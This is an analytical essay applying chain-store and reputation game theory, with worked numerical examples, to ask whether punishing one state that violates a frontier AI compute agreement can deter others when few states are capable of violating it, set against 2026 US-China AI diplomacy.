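# Limits of reputation-based deterrence when few states can violate an AI agreement

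## The argument for punishing one violator to deter the next

Reputation-based deterrence means punishing one offender partly to change what others expect to happen to them if they offend too. Governments appeal to it when they defend sanctions, alliances and treaties. It also offers a reason to enforce any future frontier AI agreement, in which states would limit the development of the most capable AI systems, even when enforcement hurts the enforcer.

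Suppose an agreement caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model, and one member state trains a model far over the cap. The same state makes a component that every advanced chip factory needs. The enforcer (the state or coalition that decides whether to punish a violation) could cut off trade with it, but this would cost the enforcer, say, $100 billion in missing chips and idle factories. In return, the violator's AI programme might slow somewhat, or its government might offer partial concessions. Suppose the enforcer values these possible benefits at $30 billion. The sanctions would then leave it $70 billion worse off.

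Penalties do rebound in this way. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China put export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers depend on, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. In September 2026 the two governments were still working to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The tariffs were unrelated to an AI agreement, but a state that controls a scarce input could respond to AI sanctions in the same way.

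The argument for imposing the sanctions anyway is that they may deter other potential violators, meaning states able to break the agreement in a way that matters. If the enforcer lets the violation pass, these states may conclude that it will never punish anyone when punishment is expensive. Accepting the $70 billion loss may make them think again, because it would build the enforcer's reputation for resolve. A reputation for resolve is others' belief, based on the enforcer's past actions, that it will punish future violations.

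Exemplary enforcement is punishment meant to deter later violators that costs the enforcer more (C) than it gains from the current violator (B). It is worthwhile only if B + D is greater than C, where D is the value to the enforcer of preventing later violations. Many costly sanctions don't meet this definition. If cutting off trade would cost the enforcer $100 billion but stop a forbidden training run, and the enforcer values stopping the run at more than that, it has enough reason to act even if no other state is watching.

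In the example, whether punishment is worthwhile depends on D, which is easier to assume than to calculate. Suppose each later violation would do the enforcer $50 billion of harm, and punishing this one cuts the chance of each by 20 percentage points. Each later opportunity to violate then adds 0.2 × 50 = $10 billion to D, and the enforcer needs seven of them to break even. If only three other states could break the agreement, and each has one opportunity, D is $30 billion and the enforcer would do better to let the violation pass. But if a later violation would do $500 billion of harm, a single opportunity is enough to justify punishment, so having few potential violators doesn't by itself defeat the argument.

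The 20-point figure is the least well-supported part of the calculation. Observers already know that sanctions are expensive for the enforcer. It isn't obvious why seeing the enforcer impose them once should change what observers expect next time, when sanctions will be just as expensive.

### Selten's chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten built a game around this puzzle in 1978, which Milgrom and Roberts restate in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982). A chain store operates in several identical markets, say 20 towns. In each town, one local rival is considering opening a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each sees everything that happened in earlier towns. If a rival stays out, the chain keeps its monopoly in that town. If the rival enters, the chain must either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

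| What happens in one town | Chain store | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rival enters, chain shares | 0 | 1 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | −1 | 0 |

The ones and zeros follow Milgrom and Roberts's scale, while the 0.5 and the −1 are illustrative. Selten's argument depends only on the order of each player's payoffs. Both players like a price war least; the chain likes an undisturbed monopoly best, and the rival likes a shared market best. In an AI agreement, staying out corresponds to complying, entering to violating, sharing to tolerating the violation, and fighting to imposing sanctions.

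Most people who meet this game think the chain should fight early. If one price war in the first town frightens off the other 19 rivals, the chain ends with −1 + 19 = 18, compared with 0 if it shares every town. Even if it has to fight five times before the rest give up, it ends with 10. Selten himself suggested that a chain would fight in the early rounds and share a market only near the end. The argument for punishing one violator to deter the next is the same, with states in place of shops.

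Reasoning backward starts with the last town, where the chain has no later rivals to deter. If the twentieth rival enters, a price war would cost the chain 1 and gain it nothing, so the chain shares the market. The rival can work this out beforehand, so it enters whatever happened in the other 19 towns.

Fighting in the nineteenth town can't deter the twentieth rival, who will enter in any case, so the chain has nothing to gain from a price war there. It would therefore share that market too, and the nineteenth rival, who can work this out, enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18, then 17, and so on back to the first, so every rival enters and the chain never fights.

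The conclusion holds even if the chain's past behavior contradicts it. If the chain has fought all of the first 19 rivals, the game's logic still implies that the twentieth should enter and expect no fight. Milgrom and Roberts consider this central to the paradox, since no amount of observed fighting makes a rival doubt that the chain will hold back next time. Applied to AI, it would mean that an enforcer loses $70 billion and gains nothing in return.

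The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the line of challengers has a known end, since the reasoning starts from the last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless supply of rivals, a credible threat to fight can sustain itself, although many other patterns of play can too. The second assumption is that every rival knows the chain prefers sharing to fighting, knows that the other rivals know it, and so on without limit.

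Milgrom and Roberts, like David Kreps and Robert Wilson in a companion paper, drop the assumption that challengers know what type of enforcer they face. A tough enforcer would punish even with no one watching, while a weak one punishes only if that deters others. If challengers think there is even a small chance that the enforcer is tough, a weak enforcer has reason to punish early to keep them unsure. Most challengers foresee this and stay out, and the weak enforcer starts to give way only when few challenges remain.

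On this account, an enforcer's reputation is what others believe about traits they can't observe directly, such as how much pain its government will bear. This helps explain the 20-point figure. Punishment can change observers' expectations a lot when they are unsure what kind of enforcer they face, but hardly at all when they are already sure.

### Where an AI agreement may not fit

When an enforcer faces many similar challengers, the restored argument gives it good reason to accept losses from punishing one in order to deter the others. A frontier AI agreement may differ from the chain-store case in at least three respects: it may face few potential violators, one violation may settle the outcome, and the potential violators may differ greatly in power.

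The number of potential violators matters because a reputation is valuable only if its owner can use it. Milgrom and Roberts find that the value of a reputation, and what a firm will sacrifice to build one, rise with the number of future occasions to use it. A chain with stores in 20 towns has 19 later chances to benefit from a price war in the first. An enforcer facing three capable states may have two or three. But one state can face the same temptation every year, so the relevant number is future challenges rather than states. How few challenges can remain before deterrence fails is a question for theory and laboratory games.

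A decisive violation is one that, if it succeeds, leaves the enforcer unable to reverse it or to punish it without suffering unacceptable harm itself. The chain store faces no such threat, because a rival who wins one town takes only that town and leaves the chain just as strong in the next. If a state could use a forbidden AI system to gain a lasting lead over everyone else, there might be no later violation to deter, and a reputation for punishing after the fact would be of little use. The size of the potential gain also makes deterrence harder. Milgrom and Roberts note that a price war needn't drive the rival out, only push its return from entering below what it could earn elsewhere. Few sanctions could make a violation less attractive than compliance to a state that expects to come out permanently ahead. However, an enforcer with so much at stake in a single violation has every reason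 to stop it whether or not doing so deters others, so it doesn't need the reputational argument.

Unequal power weakens the inference from one case to the next. Selten's markets are identical, so a price war in one town is good evidence that entering the next would also start one. An enforcer that punishes a middle-sized economy has shown that it will accept the losses from punishing an economy of that size. A superpower that can retaliate with export bans or something worse might reasonably decide that the example doesn't apply to it. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, rivals differ only in how well each would do by staying out, and some enter even when they are certain to face a price war. The strongest potential violator may likewise break the agreement even when it is certain to be punished.

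These are separate objections to the retail analogy, and each can hold without the others. If the cost of training dangerous systems fell far enough, dozens of states could break an agreement, and any one of them might do so decisively. Two equally matched powers could commit small breaches against each other for decades without any single breach being decisive. Many potential violators could include one state so powerful that nobody dares to punish it. The objections also call for different remedies. Faster detection gives an enforcer more time before a violation becomes decisive, but it doesn't increase the number of potential violators or weaken the strongest of them.

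### US-China diplomacy in December 2026

No such agreement exists. The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has accepted a binding limit on developing it.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the United States and China decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new round of AI safety talks. In September China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, after a meeting in New York between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a gap between this private diplomacy and the public line in Washington. Bessent was proposing that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, while in the same week President Trump told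 the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The Washington summit that followed produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) judged that the summit left the countries' technology competition unresolved.

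Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and China's official account of the AI discussion was one line long, as Thorbecke (2026) noted on 1 December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The two governments had planned a session of the new dialogue for November, but it is unclear from press accounts whether it took place.

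Bessent also said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so it would leave both countries free to train whatever systems they like.

The United States is already using some of the tools an enforcer might want to hold in reserve. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Washington can't threaten a future violator with a restriction it has already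 imposed, although it could offer to lift it in return for compliance.

An enforcer would also need to know that a violation had happened. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe several ways each country could check whether the other was keeping its AI commitments. They judge that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments could accept will take more research and testing.

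## Game theory on the number of future challenges

Whether reputation can deter violations depends partly on how many challenges are still to come. It also depends on what challengers believe at the start, how much they gain by violating, and how much punishing them hurts the enforcer. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) includes all four factors in a mathematical model, which can be used to calculate how many future challenges are enough for deterrence.

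### The Kreps-Wilson model

Challengers move in turn, as in Selten's game. A challenger gets 0 if it stays out. If it violates the agreement, it gets b, a number between 0 and 1, when the enforcer tolerates the violation, and b − 1, which is a loss, when the enforcer punishes it. The enforcer gets a payoff of a when a challenger stays out, 0 when it tolerates a violation, and −1 when it punishes one.

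Those are the payoffs of a weak enforcer. A tough enforcer gets 0 from punishing and −1 from tolerating, so it always punishes. Before the first challenge, challengers believe the enforcer is tough with probability δ (the prior), and they revise this belief as they see how it responds to challenges.

The relevant quantities are b, the violator's gain as a share of what punishment costs it, and a, the harm a violation does to the enforcer as a multiple of the enforcer's net cost of punishing. Because both are ratios, the two sides' costs need not be the same amount of money.

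A challenger that violates the agreement gains b for certain and loses 1 if it is punished. So it violates when it thinks the probability of punishment is below b, and complies when it thinks the probability is above b.

With one challenge left, a weak enforcer has no future challengers to deter, so it never punishes. The challenger therefore expects punishment with probability p, its current belief that the enforcer is tough, and stays out if p is above b.

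With two challengers left, a weak enforcer sometimes punishes to appear tough. It does so just often enough that a punishment raises the belief that it is tough to b, the level at which the last challenger is indifferent between challenging and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a punishment is p divided by the total chance of punishment from both types, so that chance must be p/b. The first of the two challengers stays out if p/b is greater than b, or equivalently if p is above b².

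The same reasoning applies to each extra challenge. With n challenges left, the chance of punishment is p/bⁿ⁻¹, capped at 1, and the challenger stays out if p is above bⁿ. Because b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so a slight suspicion of toughness is enough to deter the challenger when many challenges remain.

The belief stays the same if a round passes without a violation. If the enforcer punishes a violation, the belief rises to bⁿ⁻¹, unless it was already higher. If the enforcer ever tolerates one, the belief falls to zero and stays there, since a tough enforcer would never have done that. Every later challenger then violates, by Selten's backward reasoning.

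### Four challenges to deter the first

Suppose the prior is 10% and b = 0.5, meaning a violator gains half as much as it would lose if punished. A challenger stays out if it thinks punishment is more likely than not. The table gives the chances when the belief is still 10%.

| Challenges left, including this one | Chance that a weak enforcer punishes | Chance of punishment overall | Challenger's choice |
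|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | Violate |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | Violate |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | Violate |
| 4 | 78% | 80% | Stay out |
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | Stay out |

The first challenger stays out only if at least four challenges remain, counting its own, so in a line of three it violates at once. In a line of 20, the first 17 stay out whichever type the enforcer is. A weak enforcer receives 17a from them and has an expected payoff of zero from the last three.

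A weak enforcer bluffs in early rounds because giving in would invite challenges in all the later ones. Near the end, few rounds are left to protect, so it starts to give in.

With three challenges left, a weak enforcer punishes a third of the time because it would have reason to abandon a policy of always or never punishing. If it always punished, the next challenger would learn nothing from a punishment, since both types would punish. The belief that the enforcer is tough would stay at 10%, below the 25% needed to keep a challenger out with two left, and the enforcer would lose by punishing and gain nothing in return. If it never punished, a punishment would prove toughness and deter every remaining challenger, so a weak enforcer would gain by punishing after all. If it punishes a third of the time, a punishment raises the belief to exactly 25%. The next challenger is then indifferent and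 stays out with probability 1/a. This is worth 1 on average to the enforcer, which equals its loss from punishing. The government doesn't have to randomize deliberately, as long as outsiders can't predict its decision any better than these odds.

In the example, seventeen rounds without a challenge do not improve the enforcer's reputation, which is still at 10% when the eighteenth challenger arrives. Punishing a challenge doesn't improve it either when five or more challenges remain, since both types of enforcer would punish. A weak enforcer punishes at that stage only because its reputation would collapse if it were seen to give in.

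That collapse is a strong assumption. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they made reputation easy to destroy, and remark that its power seems to come from its fragility. With five challenges left, their argument works only if tolerating a violation pushes the belief below 1/16, or about 6%. A government that lets a violation pass can usually offer a reason, such as doubtful evidence or ongoing negotiations. If observers half believe the excuse and the belief falls only from 10% to 7%, the next challenger still stays out, and a weak enforcer does better to tolerate the violation and save its money.

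The other weakness is that deterrence depends heavily on the prior when there are few challengers. With b = 0.5, a prior of one in a thousand keeps challengers out while more than ten challenges remain. But the first of three challengers stays out only if the prior is above 12.5%, and the first of two only if it is above 25%. Kreps and Wilson admit that small changes in their assumptions about challengers' uncertainty greatly alter play, and that "nothing in the theory of games" helps to choose among such assumptions.

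Harsher penalties can make up for a small number of future challenges. If b were 0.3, so that the punishment was more than three times as large as the violator's gain, two challenges would be enough at a prior of 10%, because 0.3² is 9%. More challenges are needed when the gain is nearly as large as the penalty, which matters most for decisive violations.

### When punishment costs more than a violation

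The table assumes that a is greater than 1, meaning that a violation hurts the enforcer more than punishing it would. This may not be true when sanctions are costly. At most, punishment keeps every later challenger out. With n − 1 challenges still to come, this is worth (n − 1)a, so bluffing can benefit the enforcer only if (n − 1)a is at least 1.

If sanctions have a net cost of $70 billion and each violation does $50 billion of harm, as assumed earlier, a is about 0.71. Even if deterrence were perfect, at least two later challenges would be needed to justify the sanctions, because preventing one violation would save only $50 billion and preventing two would save $100 billion. The earlier calculation needed seven because it assumed that punishment would cut the chance of each violation by only 20 percentage points.

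When a weak enforcer faces only two or three states, each with one chance to violate, bluffing can make sense only if a violation does a lot of harm relative to the net cost of punishing. With two states, the harm from a single violation must at least equal that cost. With three, it must be at least half the cost. If sanctions cost a net $300 billion and a violation does $50 billion of harm, the enforcer must face at least six later challenges before bluffing can make sense.

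When the condition fails, challengers can work this out too, so they no longer expect a weak enforcer to bluff. Reputation then adds nothing, and deterrence depends only on the chance that the enforcer is tough. The table gives the prior probability of a tough enforcer needed to keep the first challenger out when b = 0.5.

| Net cost of punishing | First of two challengers | First of three challengers |
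|---|---|---|
| Less than the harm from one violation | 25% | 12.5% |
| Between one and two times the harm | 50% | 25% |
| More than twice the harm | 50% | 50% |

The $70 billion example falls in the middle row. With three challenges expected, potential violators would have to believe there is at least a 25% chance that the enforcer is tough, twice the figure that applies when sanctions are cheap. If sanctions cost more than $100 billion net, having three challengers instead of one makes no difference.

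Delay makes the condition harder to meet. Kreps and Wilson show that a weak enforcer gives in at the first challenge if it values each round at less than 1/(1 + a) of the round before it. This limit is 0.58 when a is 0.71. An enforcer that discounts the future by 10% a year and expects a challenge every six years values the next one at 0.56 of the present one. Even deterring an endless series of $50 billion violations would then be worth only about $65 billion today, less than the $70 billion that the sanctions cost.

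### How many tests a reputation takes

Milgrom and Roberts predict much the same behavior from different assumptions. In their model, the cost of punishing varies between enforcers, and every enforcer that weighs this cost would rather share a single market than fight. But challengers think there is a small chance that the enforcer follows a fixed rule of always fighting. An enforcer willing to fight with a given number of markets left is also willing to fight with more left. When few markets remain and fighting is expensive enough, no enforcer that weighs the cost will fight.

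They also calculate how many challengers could test an enforcer that punishes every time. Suppose an unpunished violation is worth 1 to each challenger, a punished violation is worth 0, and staying out is worth at least 0.75. If challengers see about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the enforcer always punishes, at most four will violate before the rest are deterred. The limit rises to nine if they see a one-in-a-million chance, and to 14 if they see a one-in-a-billion chance.

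These limits stay the same however many challengers there are, which is why having many matters so much. A chain with 100 towns could fight four price wars and face no challenge in the other 96. An enforcer with only three capable states to worry about might have to confront all three before it establishes its reputation. Deterrence could take hold sooner, since four is the maximum, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that this will happen before all three states have challenged the enforcer.

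Rewards for compliance strengthen reputation-based deterrence. When states gain more from complying, fewer of them test the enforcer at any given level of reputation. Punishing a violation then prevents more later challenges, so more enforcers are willing to punish, which makes violating less attractive still. Milgrom and Roberts describe this as a snowballing effect. An AI agreement that shared chips or research with members in good standing could therefore deter violations even if its enforcer started with a weaker reputation.

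They also give an example in which two challengers are enough for deterrence to work. The enforcer loses 0.2 by punishing and gains 1 if a challenger stays out. It would prefer to tolerate violations, and the first challenger knows this. The enforcer thinks there is an even chance that the second challenger knows it too. If the second challenger doesn't know, it can't rule out that the enforcer punishes automatically, so it stays out if it sees the first one punished. By punishing the first challenger, the enforcer therefore loses 0.2 and has a half chance of gaining 1, for an expected net gain of 0.3. The first challenger can follow this reasoning, so it stays out even though it knows that the enforcer dislikes punishing.

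So private knowledge that the enforcer hates sanctions isn't enough to destroy its reputation, but the example depends on punishment being cheap. The enforcer won't punish if doing so costs more than half of what deterring the second challenger is worth. If punishing costs $70 billion and deterrence is worth $50 billion, the cost is far above the $25 billion limit.

### News about the enforcer from outside the dispute

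Challengers in these models learn about the enforcer only from how it treats violators, but governments reveal much more. Trade figures show how much they depend on a violator's exports, legislators vote on compensation for damaged industries, and companies lobby in public. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds this kind of news to the game. At the end of every round, all players see a noisy signal of the enforcer's type, whatever happened in the dispute.

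New information about a weak enforcer is unfavorable on average, so it erodes the enforcer's reputation and makes a reputation less worth maintaining. But having more future challengers makes a reputation for toughness more valuable, so the two effects work in opposite directions.

Dilmé and Kolb find that the outcome depends on the cost of punishing. Up to a certain ceiling on that cost, a long enough line of challengers deters the early ones however small the prior, as Kreps and Wilson found. Above the ceiling, if the prior is low enough, the first challenger violates no matter how long the line is. Even a very patient enforcer, to which permanent deterrence is worth an enormous amount, can face this outcome, because the ceiling stays finite even as the enforcer comes to value the distant future as much as the present.

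An endless line of future challengers does little to strengthen a weak enforcer's incentive to punish if its reputation wears out quickly. Suppose the enforcer has just punished someone, and let T be the average number of rounds before bad news lowers its reputation enough that challengers violate again. Even for a very patient enforcer, punishing is worth at most T − 1 times the value of a quiet round. If the reputation lasts four rounds on average, that limit is the value of three quiet rounds, however many challengers are still to come.

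Their formulas give a rough size for the ceiling if b stays at 0.5 and the noise in the signals follows a bell curve. If the news typically cuts the odds of toughness by a fifth each round, the ceiling for a patient enforcer is between two and five times the value of a quiet round. The $70 billion example, where punishing costs 1.4 times the harm from a violation, is below that ceiling. If the news typically cuts the odds by nearly two-thirds each round, the ceiling is at most 1.25 times that value, and the example is above it.

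Selten's result, in which nobody is deterred, holds when news is perfectly revealing, and Kreps and Wilson's holds when news is uninformative. A little noise can help a weak enforcer at some levels of reputation but not others.

These ceilings apply to very long lines of challengers, which an agreement with three capable states doesn't have, but the mechanism probably matters more there. A round in the model is the interval between one chance to violate and the next. If those chances come years apart, challengers will see several budgets, elections and trade disputes in between, and may have a fair idea of the enforcer's type before it next has to act. This doesn't hurt an enforcer that really is tough, since the news will tend to confirm it.

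### One state with many opportunities

Even a few potential violators can pose many challenges, since one state can violate repeatedly. Kreps and Wilson say that a single rival with N opportunities to challenge produces the same equilibrium as N rivals with one each, but they leave the proof to the reader.

A rival that will be back has a reason to test the enforcer that a one-time challenger lacks, because if the test exposes a weak enforcer, the rival can violate freely from then on. Consider a case with four opportunities left, where the gain from an unpunished violation, b, is 0.5 and the prior probability that the enforcer is strong is 10%. If the rival violates now, there is a 20% chance that the enforcer gives in, which brings the rival 0.5 now and on each of the three later occasions. There is an 80% chance of punishment, which loses it 0.5 and leaves it with later prospects worth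 0.625. Testing now is therefore worth 0.5 overall. Waiting until three opportunities are left is worth 0.8, because by then a weak enforcer is much more likely to give in. So the rival waits, as each separate challenger would have done.

Dividing an agreement's obligations into smaller decisions can therefore delay violations. With a prior of 10%, a state that has two chances to violate, each a huge training run, violates at the first. If the same stakes are divided into 20 smaller decisions, such as whether to declare a data center or admit an inspector, the state complies in the first 17. Kreps and Wilson divide the game into ever smaller pieces and find that, in the limit, the challenger waits until "the very last instant".

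The division works only if the enforcer can punish small breaches with small penalties that also cost it less to impose. If each of the 20 breaches does $5 billion of harm but the only available response is still a trade cutoff with a net cost of $70 billion, one cutoff would have to deter at least 14 later breaches to be justified.

For reputation to deter, opportunities to violate the agreement also have to come one after another, because a punishment can't influence a state that has already made its decision. Khachatryan and Lukyanov (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Partial Reputation Spillovers*, find that in a game with two markets, a weak incumbent gives in to both rivals when they enter at once. But Fudenberg and Kreps (1987), in *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, identify conditions under which facing many opponents at once gives much the same result as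 facing them in sequence, as well as cases where the result is dramatically different. If one state's violation would set off a race in which the others broke the agreement within weeks, an enforcer couldn't safely count three states as three occasions to use its reputation.

A returning rival's patience can also make it harder for an enforcer to build a reputation. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, points to earlier work in which an enforcer can do badly against a single opponent that is just as patient as itself, even though the opponent sees its whole record. In models of that kind, the enforcer's patience helps it build a reputation, but the opponent's patience undermines the effort. A government that expects to live under an agreement for decades might accept losses for the sake of later information, while a shop deciding whether to open in one town has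 little reason to do so.

The equivalence also requires the enforcer to know what the rival stands to gain. If the enforcer doesn't know this, the rival also has reason to build a reputation, and the game becomes a contest of endurance. The rival's first violation must also not be decisive. Repeated opportunities are therefore most likely to make reputation an effective deterrent when breaches are small and reversible, happen one after another, and carry proportionate penalties.

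### Audiences in other disputes

Even if no state will be able to violate the AI agreement again, governments in other disputes may be watching. An enforcer that backs down over AI might face more trouble over trade, territory or nuclear inspections. Milgrom and Roberts mention that the markets they study may be part of a bigger game in which the firm's best strategy is to fight in those markets. A potential violator that suspects this about the enforcer should expect punishment even if it is the last state able to break the agreement, because the enforcer would still want to deter challenges in other disputes.

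Khachatryan and Lukyanov work out when a second audience justifies punishing a challenger. In their model, a rival in a second market learns how the incumbent behaved in the first only with some probability. If that rival is inclined to stay out unless it learns that the incumbent is weak, punishing is worthwhile only if this probability is at least the net cost of punishing divided by the harm from a challenge in the second market. For sanctions with a net cost of $70 billion and one other dispute worth $50 billion, that ratio is 1.4. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one more dispute of that size wouldn't justify the sanctions even if the other rival were certain to hear about the first.

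The prospect of many future disputes might justify a costly punishment, because the benefit of deterrence grows roughly in proportion to the number of potential challengers left. If ten other governments were each considering a challenge that would do $20 billion of harm, and the punishment deterred half of them, the enforcer could save up to $100 billion.

A sanctions fight over frontier AI would be front-page news everywhere, so a lack of visibility is unlikely to be the problem. But Khachatryan and Lukyanov find that greater visibility has mixed effects on deterrence. The incumbent fights more often in the first market, yet the overall chance of entry in the second also rises, because any retreat becomes more widely known.

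The weaker assumption is that observers will treat one dispute as evidence about another. Milgrom and Roberts expect reputation to carry over between markets that challengers might reasonably regard as similar. An enforcer that accepts a $70 billion loss over AI has given good evidence that it would accept a $2 billion loss over steel, but steel exporters probably expected that already, so the enforcer gains little from showing it. A record of winning $2 billion trade disputes, in turn, is weak evidence of what a government will do when the loss is 35 times larger. An expensive punishment could really sway only governments that are considering challenges about as costly to punish and that have doubts about the same trait, such as the enforcer's tolerance for economic pain, and there may not be many of those.

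An enforcer may not want other challengers to see how it responds to a violation. Fudenberg and Kreps show that an incumbent can be better off when each opponent sees only its own contest, even in cases where reputation would otherwise dominate play. A government that expects to back down over AI has a motive to insist that the case is unique, so that other challengers draw no conclusions from it. Potential violators who hear that argument before any violation may reasonably infer that the enforcer is preparing to back down.

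## Game theory on a single violation that settles the outcome

The models so far assume that the enforcer faces each new challenger with its power intact. A decisive violation may destroy that power, increase the violator's prize, and leave no later challenge to deter.

### A prize as large as the penalty

In Kreps and Wilson's model, deterrence depends on b, the violator's gain as a share of what punishment costs it. Suppose sanctions would cost a violator $200 billion, and potential violators believe there is a 10% chance that the enforcer is tough. The table shows how many challenges must remain, including the current one, for a potential violator to comply.

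| Gain from the violation | b | Challenges needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.5 | 4 |
| $180 billion | 0.9 | 22 |
| $198 billion | 0.99 | 230 |
| More than $200 billion | Above 1 | No number is enough |

Kreps and Wilson restrict b to values below 1, so in their model certain punishment always deters. If b is above 1, a violator gains even when sanctions are certain, so its beliefs about the enforcer's resolve no longer affect its decision.

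In the model, a violator keeps its gain after punishment, but an enforcer may be able to deter a violation by making it likely to fail, which is called denial. If a lasting lead in AI is worth $1 trillion to a state, a $200 billion penalty won't deter it. If the enforcer can cut the violation's chance of success to 10%, the expected gain falls to $100 billion and b returns to 0.5.

### No later challenge to deter

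A weak enforcer has no reason to punish a violation that settles the outcome, but it may not know whether a violation will do so. In the earlier example, sanctions had a net cost of $70 billion and could at best prevent two later violations, saving $50 billion each. If the current violation has more than a 30% chance of settling the outcome despite the sanctions, the expected savings are below $70 billion, and a weak enforcer does better not to impose sanctions.

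In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Repeated encounters can't sustain a truce between them, however much they care about the future, because the victim of a successful ambush is dead and can't retaliate.

An enforcer might still have a reputation from earlier, smaller disputes. But with b at 0.9, the last challenger complies only if it is 90% sure the enforcer is tough. A few sanctions against minor violators are unlikely to make it that confident, since a weak enforcer might have imposed them too.

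### No power left to punish

If a successful violation leaves the enforcer unable to punish, a tough enforcer can do no more afterwards than a weak one. Deterrence then depends on whether the enforcer will act while the violation is still under way.

Treisman argues in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that a state with limited resources should sometimes give in to one challenger so that it can deter others. This can hold even if the challenger's long-run aims are unlimited, as long as each demand is limited. But Treisman adds that yielding is never rational against a challenger that seeks to destroy its adversary in a single round. Conceding saves resources for later contests, which a destroyed state would not have.

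The exception may not apply if a rival uses AI to dominate world trade. The enforcer might end up poorer and weaker but still able to govern itself. It would then have something to lose by resisting, and might reasonably give in.

### Why theory predicts action before the shift

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there are settlements that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational governments may still fail to reach one, partly because a state about to become much stronger can't bind itself not to use its new strength. Its rival may attack first to avoid the terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

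*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Suppose two states share a stream of benefits, and each currently has an even chance of winning a war against the other. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. For the enforcer, fighting now is worth half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the original total.

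If a new AI system raised the rival's chance of winning to 80%, the rival could expect 64% of the total from a later war. The enforcer would have to offer it that much to avoid that war, leaving itself 36%. A patient enforcer would therefore rather fight now. If the rival's chance rose only to 60%, the enforcer could keep 52% and would prefer to settle.

When states are very patient, the enforcer attacks if the rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of benefits that survives a war, is greater than the share that war destroys. In this example, the enforcer attacks if the rise is more than 25 percentage points.

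The speed of the shift also matters, because the rival can compensate the enforcer only until its own rise is complete. Suppose the enforcer values each year at 95% of the one before. If the rise to 80% takes one year, the most the enforcer can get peacefully is everything for that year and 36% from then on. This is worth 39.2% of the total, slightly less than the 40% from fighting. If the rise takes two years in equal steps, the enforcer can have everything for both years and 36% from then on. This is worth 42.2%, so it has no reason to attack.

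Punishment is much less attractive after the shift, when the enforcer has a 20% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 16% of the total, compared with 36% from settling. The rival knows this, so it can ignore threats to fight later. Fearon points out that if the declining state could commit itself to fighting later, its bargaining position wouldn't weaken and it wouldn't need to attack first. A reputation for resolve might provide that commitment, but only if there are more disputes to come.

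The same model gives reason to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Even if a violation raised the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, a patient enforcer would attack only if war destroyed less than a third of what was at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more, so the model better supports less destructive, more limited action. But it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as an immediate one. If the rival's AI let it win later with almost no destruction, settling would leave the enforcer with almost nothing, so the enforcer might accept far greater losses to act in time.

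Writers on AI disagree about how strong this pressure would be. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that policymakers with no experience of such a system may dismiss the danger as science fiction, but argues that they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they saw a rival gaining a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that it would be difficult for the United States to promise credibly not to exploit such an advantage if adversaries were very confident that it would exploit it, but more promising if they were unsure.

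Governments seem to have often felt this pressure without acting on it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started such a war. Fearon argues that fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably didn't cause the war by itself.

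Unlike the economic growth behind some power shifts, a forbidden training run is a government's choice. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which are also choices. In their model, if rivals can see the decision to invest, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may try to present its new power as a fait accompli, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone. The threat of preventive action can therefore deter violations, but it depends on good information.

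### When stopping a violation pays for itself

A decisive violation also gives the enforcer more to lose. If a successful violation would cost the enforcer $1 trillion and intervention would cost $70 billion, intervention is worthwhile whenever it cuts the violation's chance of success by more than seven percentage points. An enforcer that gains from intervening is the "tough" type in the chain-store models.

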